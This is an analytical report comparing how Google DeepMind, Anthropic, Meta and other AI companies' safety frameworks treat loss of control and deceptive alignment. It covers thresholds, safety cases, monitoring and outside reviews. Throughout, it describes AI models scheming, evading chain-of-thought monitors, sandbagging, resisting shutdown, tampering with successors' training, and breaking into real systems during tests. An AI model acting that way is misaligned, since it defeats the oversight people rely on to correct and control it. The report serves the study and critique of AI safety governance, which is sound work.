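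"Misaligned AI" appeared only under future work, where the company wrote that systems acting against humans might require new evaluations and controls. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework as a complement to the company's alignment research. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a research programme has no threshold at which a release must wait.

This version had a more exact testing schedule than any the company has published since, though a critic titled a forum post about it *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. The company aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. In version 2.0, it promised only to test them "regularly".

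### Version 2.0: two thresholds and two safety cases

Google DeepMind released the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) a week before the Paris AI summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). In it, the company defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". This is broader than the usual meaning, because it would include a model that openly refused to shut down and had never pretended to be obedient. The company did not say how likely the risk was.

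Both thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, which here means working out how to get around oversight in pursuit of a goal. Its two parts are situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the model's setting, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. For instance, a coding agent might notice that nobody reviews a certain folder and then do unauthorised work there.

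A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company's uncertainty is enough to trigger the threshold, even if testers never catch the model doing anything wrong. The safeguard at Level 1 is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought in high-stakes uses. At Level 2, the model reasons so well that the company cannot rule out the danger even with monitoring. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for Level 2 and said it was researching one.

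The company also outlined how a developer could show that a model was safe using a safety case, an argument that a risk is low enough, which others can assess. The developer could argue that the model was below Level 1 and therefore incapable of seriously undermining control. If not, it could argue that monitoring would catch the model even if it tried. Testers would check the second argument with a control evaluation, in which they attack the safeguards to see whether harmful behaviour gets through. This approach assumes that the model would try to undermine control, so developers don't have to measure what it is inclined to do.

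Version 2.0 set a threshold for deceptive alignment but committed Google DeepMind to little, though the company called its approach "industry leading" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company wrote that AI developers in general "should" produce safety cases, and it warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### Version 3.0: firmer on AI research, weaker on deception

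*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind had expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported this as one of the new threats the company added.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was weaker on deception itself than its predecessor, although someone who read only the news coverage would have concluded that the commitment had grown. The company kept both levels but called the whole section "illustrative only" and attached no acceptance criterion. It changed its description of monitoring at Level 1 from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation", and it dropped the two safety cases and the control evaluations.

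Under the expansion, a model that reached one of the thresholds for machine-learning research needed a safety case before large-scale use inside the company, as well as before release. Flynn and colleagues explained that such models might act without direction and would probably become part of building and deploying AI. The company was thus starting to manage misalignment based on how useful a model was for research instead of how able it was to deceive.

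Google DeepMind left misalignment off its list of risk domains "because of its exploratory nature". Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does the same, covering four domains and mentioning misalignment as an additional, exploratory approach. The company also described its new threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory and the research behind it as "nascent", but it still put manipulation on the list, recommended a security level for it and applied the acceptance rules for misuse to it.

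Immature science alone therefore can't explain why the company treated manipulation and deceptive alignment differently. The company may have found manipulation less embarrassing to admit because it is a form of misuse. A more innocent possibility is that it could extend its existing misuse procedure to manipulation, whereas showing that a deceptive model is safe requires methods that are still new.

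### Version 3.1: how the tracked threshold works

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) merges misalignment and machine-learning research into one category. It also introduces Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones. Tracked levels mark a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm, and critical levels a heightened risk of severe harm. The company doesn't quantify either kind of harm in deaths or dollars.

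The joint category has one tracked level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, whose definition repeats the old Level 1 almost word for word. The company had listed this ability as an illustrative critical level, but now uses it as an operative threshold for less serious harm.

When a model reaches this threshold, the company must periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. The company may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities, and the quality of the company's defences. The assessment must also cover high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. If the risk from internal use would be unacceptable without further safeguards, the company must add them.

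Before the company releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, its "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable, either because safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or because the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. To develop the model further, the company needs only security that it considers adequate or a judgment that the benefits of openly releasing the model outweigh the risks.

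The company requires a safety case only at a critical level, and both critical levels in the joint category concern AI research.

| | Stealth and Situational Awareness (tracked) | Machine-learning research (critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| What triggers it | The company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |
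| Warning before the threshold | Early-warning tests | Early-warning tests and a separate alert threshold |
| Evidence for approval | Assessment of remaining risk | The same assessment and a safety case |
| Security | Whatever the company judges adequate | Recommended Level 3 or 4, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND |

Version 3.1 sets a threshold, requires added safeguards, and bars deployment until it is approved, which is most of what the binding level requires. It falls short mainly because its acceptance criterion is nearly circular, since the risk is acceptable once safeguards have made it acceptable. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers have a similar weakness, but Google DeepMind comes closer to binding itself because its duty to assess and approve applies to this threshold specifically.

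### Whether the merger strengthened coverage

Under version 3.0, a model could reach either misalignment level without the company having to do anything. The company must now assess the risk and approve the model's deployment, including some uses that the public never sees. These duties also begin earlier, because the tracked level is lower than the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, welcomes tracked levels for this reason and recommends that other companies consider them.

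There is also a reasonable argument for combining the two risks. A model that does much of a laboratory's research has many opportunities to tamper with its successors or the systems that monitor it, so misalignment could do the most damage in such a model. The GovAI reviewer presumes that the company merged the risks because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards.

But a model can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose Google uses a model to maintain its internal security systems, and the model is excellent at hiding what it does but contributes little to AI research. It could disable the monitoring of every other model, which is surely a severe risk. Under version 3.1 it would reach only the tracked level, so the company would have to carry out periodic assessments but not write a safety case.

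On paper, the old Level 2 would have addressed this model, but version 3.1 has no equivalent. A model that became able to evade chain-of-thought monitoring would not cross any new threshold, though a careful assessor would notice that monitoring had stopped working and could refuse approval. The company has also dropped an explicit warning, included in the framework's first two versions, that it might pause further development if safeguards were not ready.

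A model reaches this threshold partly by being good at discovering details of its setting, which could include whether it is being tested. This makes it especially hard to justify approving the model because of its inclinations.

The GovAI reviewer considers this threshold arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but calls its definition "notably vague" and points out that the company does not say which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer also finds the governance section thin, because the company doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter a good deal when the acceptance criterion is mostly a matter of judgment.

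Version 3.1 is, on balance, stronger than version 3.0, but the comparison with version 2.0 is mixed. Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has turned recommendations at the lower threshold into requirements, but it has removed the higher threshold and no longer asks for a safety case specifically about deception.

### What the company's researchers cover

Google DeepMind's policy does not require a safety case for stealth, but its scientists had already written that kind of safety case. Their paper, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They warn that scheming in high-stakes uses could pose a "severe loss of control risk" and say that developers should rule out harm from it before deployment.

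Google DeepMind researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argue that a model needs both abilities to scheme successfully, so one that fails the tests is very unlikely to be capable of it. None of the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had enough of either ability. This work develops the first of the two safety cases from version 2.0 of the framework in full for an actual product.

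The paper and the policy seem to conflict on whether scheming is a severe risk or only a significant one, but they can be partly reconciled because they describe different degrees of ability. The tracked threshold requires a model to get around *basic* oversight. The researchers argue that causing severe harm would take much more stealth, about as much as the top 5% of people have. A less stealthy model might therefore cause only significant harm. But that reasoning supports a second, critical threshold for the more capable model, which version 3.1 lacks.

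The safety case in the paper also stops working once a model passes the tests. The company would then need to argue that its safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them, which is harder. A tracked-level assessment could include that argument, but the policy does not require it.

The company's practice goes further than its policy in other ways. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the part on loss of control takes up at least 30 pages, compared with 19 for the risk assessments on weapons and cyberattacks combined, though length does not show how good the tests were. That part includes an assessment of the model's alignment, with a section on cheating and overreach, although the framework says only that the company "may" consider such inclinations.

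The same report shows how the merger works for a real model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind found that the model does not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, and that people are still involved in the parts it helps to automate. On those findings, it reaches neither critical level for AI research, so the framework would not require a safety case about misalignment, however good the model was at stealth.

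### A costly risk added before the EU Code

Google DeepMind named deceptive alignment as a risk nine months before setting thresholds for it, and it set those thresholds five months before the EU published its Code of Practice. This is good evidence against the simplest version of strategic ignorance, because a company trying to avoid unwelcome knowledge would probably have waited until it was forced to act. The paper on scheming is also good evidence against it, because Google DeepMind built sixteen tests to obtain such knowledge, which a company avoiding it would not usually do.

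The evidence is limited because the EU was already drafting its Code in February 2025, so Google DeepMind may have expected a duty to cover loss of control. The company also committed to little. It set one threshold with a safeguard it already believed in and another with no safeguard, and it reserved the right to reconsider if competitors did not follow.

The later changes fit a different explanation, which is that the company is willing to study a risk but reluctant to make promises about it. Google DeepMind said its misalignment thresholds were illustrative in September 2025, seven weeks after the EU's rules took effect and one week before California enacted fines for companies that break their own frameworks. It added an acceptance process in April 2026, less than four months before EU enforcement began. Version 3.1 also sets out a procedure for deciding whether risk is acceptable, a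 decision the Code requires Google to make as a signatory. These dates are only suggestive, because models also became more capable during the same months.

The removal of Level 2 is harder to attribute to the law. In its list of changes, the company says it incorporated the exploratory misalignment domain into a combined one, but does not mention removing a threshold. It may have considered a threshold without a safeguard useless. Reaching the threshold would also have been damaging, because the company would have had to declare that it could no longer tell whether its own model was under control.

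## Anthropic: a published argument about misalignment and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes more than 65 pages on whether the company's own models might carry out sabotage. Anthropic does address misalignment, and it now tells the public far more about this risk than it used to. Six months before the report, however, it withdrew its promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

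### What the 2026 policy replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The policy addressed misalignment mainly through a threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced them.

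Anthropic wrote a case of this kind before it had to. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their work as practice for future obligations and noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly for misuse. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and published reviews by other colleagues and by METR with the report.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company released version 3.0 of the framework, a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

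The timing looks bad, because Anthropic gave up a rule just as it was running out of ways to show that nothing had triggered it. But a rule that depends on subjective judgments is a poor one, and Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the analysis but dropped the promise to stop.

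Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives a different reason for the change. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

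The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same. The company publishes its safety goals in a roadmap and grades itself on them, but calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes risk reports, every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause.

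Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misalignment. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. Such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

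For systems that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to report on their abilities and inclinations, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

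On the five-level scale, the old rule came close to binding, since it combined a threshold with a required argument and a general promise not to go ahead. The new rule is "given a threshold". It firmly requires Anthropic to publish but does not require it to stop. It improves on the old rule in one way, by applying to models far less capable than an automated researcher and covering what they are inclined to do as well as what they can do.

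Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised OpenAI's removal of persuasion, reviewed the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz thought the most important commitments were the reports, the roadmap, and the points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a big advance in capabilities. Anthropic can rewrite the whole policy at any time, so Mowshowitz concluded that it ultimately rests on trust.

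### The separate document for California

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence, rather than as SB 53 defines it. Where a law requires something more or different, Anthropic addresses it in separate documents.

Anthropic's document for SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, called it a weaker alternative to the main policy and complained that it has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the criticism and a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky,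 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

If SB 53's fines apply only to the compliance framework, Anthropic's promises about risk reports and outside reviews are probably voluntary. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, but Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to adopt one.

Anthropic revises its policy often and so has reason to want flexibility, but a wish to avoid fines could have produced the same document. Amodei's support for a stronger law suggests that Anthropic was not trying to escape regulation altogether, but it does not explain why the document that a state can enforce has no binding rules for internal deployment, the setting Anthropic considers most dangerous.

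### Eight claims about misalignment

The 186-page August report covers models as of July 15, 2026. The two most important were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE. Without the report, outsiders would have known little about Model 2.

Anthropic's argument depends on several distinctions. A model has covert capabilities if it can do harm without anyone noticing. Its misalignment is pervasive if it pursues harmful aims in nearly all situations, and context-dependent if it does so only in certain ones. The table shows Anthropic's confidence in each claim, with invented examples of what the claim is meant to cover.

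| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities | Models are "unlikely" to have them | A model hides a flaw in code that expert reviewers then approve |
| 2 | Misalignment Anthropic already knows about | Expected harm is "low" | A model known to cut corners spoils an important safety test |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | "Very unlikely" | A model pursues a hidden aim in all its work |
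| 4 | Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | A model is honest except when it works on its successor |
| 5 | Safeguards against known or context-dependent misalignment | Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" | A monitor catches the model altering training data |
| 6 | Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | Catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | A monitor catches a model that has planned around it |
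| 7 | The list of threats | "Sufficient" | Catastrophe comes by a route nobody listed |
| 8 | Misalignment that someone builds in deliberately | Risk is "low" | An employee trains a model to obey secret instructions |

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models suggests that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The company also thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that these models' particular training produced such misalignment, and its alignment test results suggest that it is "unlikely". From these four, Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

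Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the four lines are independent. As an illustration, suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is pervasively misaligned, and each line alone would lower the chance to 20%. Each line then divides the odds by four, so four independent lines lower the chance to about 0.4%. If all four would fail for the same reason, the chance stays near 20%. The actual lines partly overlap. Both the experience with earlier models and the latest tests would look reassuring if models had learned to behave well whenever they recognised a test. The adversarial experiments are less vulnerable to this problem.

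Anthropic divides Claim 5 by the kind of harm and where it begins. For internal use, it thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from reversible threats, irreversible threats, and diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work across many tasks. For example, a model might do every safety experiment a little carelessly so that no single result looks suspicious. For customer use, Anthropic thinks catastrophe is less likely to begin with, but that its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent it.

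The safeguards are weakest against the worst case, pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic would be only somewhat confident of containing. The company is therefore relying mostly on such misalignment being absent, and on the model being unable to act on it undetected. Nobody can directly observe that the misalignment is absent, so the reassurance comes largely from Claim 1, that the models are not yet good enough at hiding harmful behaviour.

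### What Anthropic concedes and what it leaves outside

Anthropic names four limitations of its argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. Models might recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

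Each of these admissions threatens a claim that the conclusion needs. If models hide harm better than Anthropic thinks, Claim 1 fails, and the argument loses its main protection against pervasive misalignment. If models recognise most tests, two of the four reasons for believing Claim 3 become much weaker. If models change suddenly, the whole argument would go out of date sooner, because a finding about July's models would be weak evidence about October's.

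The August report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Its review could catch ordinary mistakes, but it adds little on the central question, because a misaligned model would have reason to approve a flawed argument. Anthropic recognises a similar problem in version 3.4 of its policy, where it warns that models may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, which could make key evidence suspect.

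Claim 7, that the list of threats is sufficient, deserves doubt because it depends on threats that are not on the list. Unlike most of the other claims, it also has no stated degree of confidence. SaferAI found company frameworks especially weak in this area.

Anthropic treats some considerations as outside the scope of the misalignment section, and its definition of the threat excludes others. An agent that deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company's network falls under that definition only if its actions make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The full report has four threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. They do not include harmful manipulation or cyberattacks directed by people, although the EU Code requires Anthropic to assess both. Anthropic says it addresses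 other risks through its usage policy and research on social effects.

Within this scope, Anthropic disclosed much that reflects badly on it. Mowshowitz lists several of these disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that shows what it is doing. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company took eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

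In August, Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to its models' attacks on outside systems during testing. In a report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards. A company trying to avoid learning damaging facts would have had little reason to publish any of this.

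### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

They reached that conclusion mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

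Good safeguards might continue to work as models improve, but an argument based on limited capability will stop holding. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion for July but rejected much of the argument Anthropic would need to reach the same conclusion about a stronger model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion. A veto can matter even if the company does not use it, because reviewers know about it and readers cannot know how many reviews a company has blocked. METR's criticisms are therefore more persuasive than its agreement, because Anthropic had a reason to suppress them but did not.

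METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (METR 2026). The finding had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

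### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of the policy has a threshold for automated research that a company can reach in two ways. Either Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

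Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect, because research also depends on things like computing power.

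The old AI R&D-4 level required only that a model could automate entry-level research, so a model would have reached it much sooner. Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. Without one, the policy has no warning level between ordinary assistance and a doubling of progress.

In August Anthropic said that its models had not met the threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before. Its best task-based tests had become too easy to show further improvement, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic could therefore run all its tests and still learn little about whether its models had met the threshold.

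METR then examined the question with much greater access, as Anthropic gave it a private version of its risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", and said Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

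METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as a broader assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This is close to the policy's definition but is not the same measurement, because well-specified tasks are only part of a model's overall ability and are easier to test than the vaguer work researchers also do. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

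Five days later, in an amended share-sale filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect". This wording is good because if the company had to wait until it had seen progress double, the warning would come after the acceleration it was meant to prepare for.

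METR's access may not have forced the admission, although the order of events fits. Three months of faster progress lay between the August report and the November filing, and Anthropic might have changed its position without METR. The two statements also concern different things, since METR was judging the models of July and Anthropic was forecasting.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are modest for such a major event. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations to the industry, which include a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into a model, deliberately or by accident, and very high standards of evidence, because models might have tampered with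 the evidence. Apart from promises that depend on competitors, the plan does not require Anthropic to stop if it cannot make that argument.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that omits an important fact, so a company protects itself by writing more. In a safety framework, writing more adds to the company's obligations.

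The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

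The warnings about misalignment closely resemble the threats in the August report. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into the training of future models, or lead models to operate outside their intended controls. The table compares how the two documents treat particular risks, relying on Nolan's account of the filing.

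| Risk | August risk report | Share-sale filing |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage during internal use | Divided into several threats, each "likely to be mitigated" | Possible, with no estimate of likelihood |
| Models concealing their aims | Part of the argument, with recognition of tests as a limitation | Models have become better at it |
| Declining ability to measure alignment | Not one of the eight claims | A stated risk |
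| Self-preservation | Not named in the eight claims | Named |
| Diffuse sandbagging | Has its own claim | Not among the warnings Nolan describes |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Has its own claim | Not among the warnings Nolan describes |
| Harm too large for insurers to cover | Not one of the eight claims | A stated risk |

Anthropic warns investors more plainly than it does in the August report that its understanding of its models might get worse. It tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The August report allows for the possibility that models recognise tests, but its claims are about how well Anthropic understood its models at one date.

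The filing otherwise contains little about misalignment that the August report left out. This counts against the idea that Anthropic keeps such risks out of its safety documents until the law penalizes omission. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because lawyers routinely include remote risks, and a warning that something "could" happen gives almost no indication of how likely the company thinks it is. The August report is more useful for judging that because Anthropic commits itself there to words such as "unlikely", which later events can contradict.

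The two documents were also written to reassure different readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and played down the danger. Nolan called the same disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company seeking to go public. Both descriptions can be right, because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but still restrained given the existential risk it mentions.

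Mowshowitz also points out that the filing presents using AI to improve AI as a business plan, while the August report treats it as a threat. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A threshold that slowed this work would therefore cost the company more than almost any other rule it could write.

### Missing risks and missing evidence

A company can disclose a risk and still withhold the evidence about how large it is. Anthropic had the right to redact private information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

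That reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could spread the acceleration that its policy treats as dangerous. The same information is valuable to competitors, so a company would want to protect it even if it had no safety concerns. Both reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one Anthropic acted on. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had cited both kinds of reason, saying that it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal proprietary information without enough benefit to the public.

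Anthropic collected the evidence, showed it to outsiders and let them say that it was being withheld from the public, so this is not strategic ignorance. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which they would not know with an ordinary omission.

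They still cannot check the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught models to do well on them. In a mature field, an auditor can apply an agreed standard to secret records and report a pass or fail. Cotra argues that this field has no such standard yet and cannot develop one if researchers have to rely on judgments they cannot examine.

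Readers who cannot see the evidence must also decide how far to trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. METR's record partly answers this criticism, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, October and November. But each time it also agreed that the risk was low, and outsiders most need to examine its reasons for agreeing.

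Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Under terms announced on October 15, six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff had already come across a set that an earlier search had overlooked and found a fourth case of a model breaking into a real system, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

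## Companies that leave out loss of control or reduce it to one test

Nine companies besides OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Their coverage of loss of control ranges from detailed tests to nothing. Microsoft, Meta and xAI rewrote their frameworks between February and June 2026, so comparisons from 2025 are out of date for those three.

| Company | Version | Loss of control | Deceptive alignment |
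|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.0, April 2026 | Given a threshold, and close to binding | Given a threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Named, with a separate threshold for autonomy | Named, as one way to lose control |
| xAI | June 2026 | Named (given a threshold in 2025) | Named, as a tendency to deceive |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Absent, with a threshold for automated AI research | Absent |
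| Cohere | 1.0, February 2025 | Excluded with reasons | Absent |
| Naver | As listed in 2025 | At least named | Not listed separately |
| Magic, G42 | As listed in 2025 | Autonomy at least named | Not listed separately |
| NVIDIA | As listed in 2025 | Not listed | Not listed |

The last three rows rely on the *International AI Safety Report*'s list of the risks each company covers. Any of those four companies may have changed its framework since.

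### Meta's outcome-based method

In 2025, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on April 7, 2026, adds loss of control. It also describes nuclear and radiological weapons and AI-controlled machinery, such as drone swarms, as emerging risks that need more research.

Meta starts from a catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or very large financial losses. It then describes a scenario that could lead to that outcome, such as a model breaking into a company with ordinary security. It works out which abilities the model would need, such as moving through a network without setting off alarms, and tests for them, in this case on a simulated corporate network. Meta justifies this method by arguing that the outcomes worth preventing change less than models' abilities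 do.

The method is hard to apply to loss of control because nobody can list all the catastrophes that might follow. Meta therefore defines the outcomes as failures of the means people use to keep control. It tracks two such failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta reasons that many routes to catastrophe involve one or the other. This is sensible because engineers can test whether a monitor works without knowing what a model would do once it escaped the monitor.

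Testing has two stages. Meta begins with fairly simple checks, including whether a model can:

- complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- change its score on a safety test when testers prompt it to
- carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task, while still doing the main task well

If a model passes any of these, Meta runs harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, or recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without monitors noticing. Like Google DeepMind, Meta counts uncertainty against the model, treating it as able to evade detection if the company "cannot rule out" that ability.

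Meta also tests what models are inclined to do. It gives thresholds of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a test it calls Agent Misalignment, but describes them as illustrative and open to revision.

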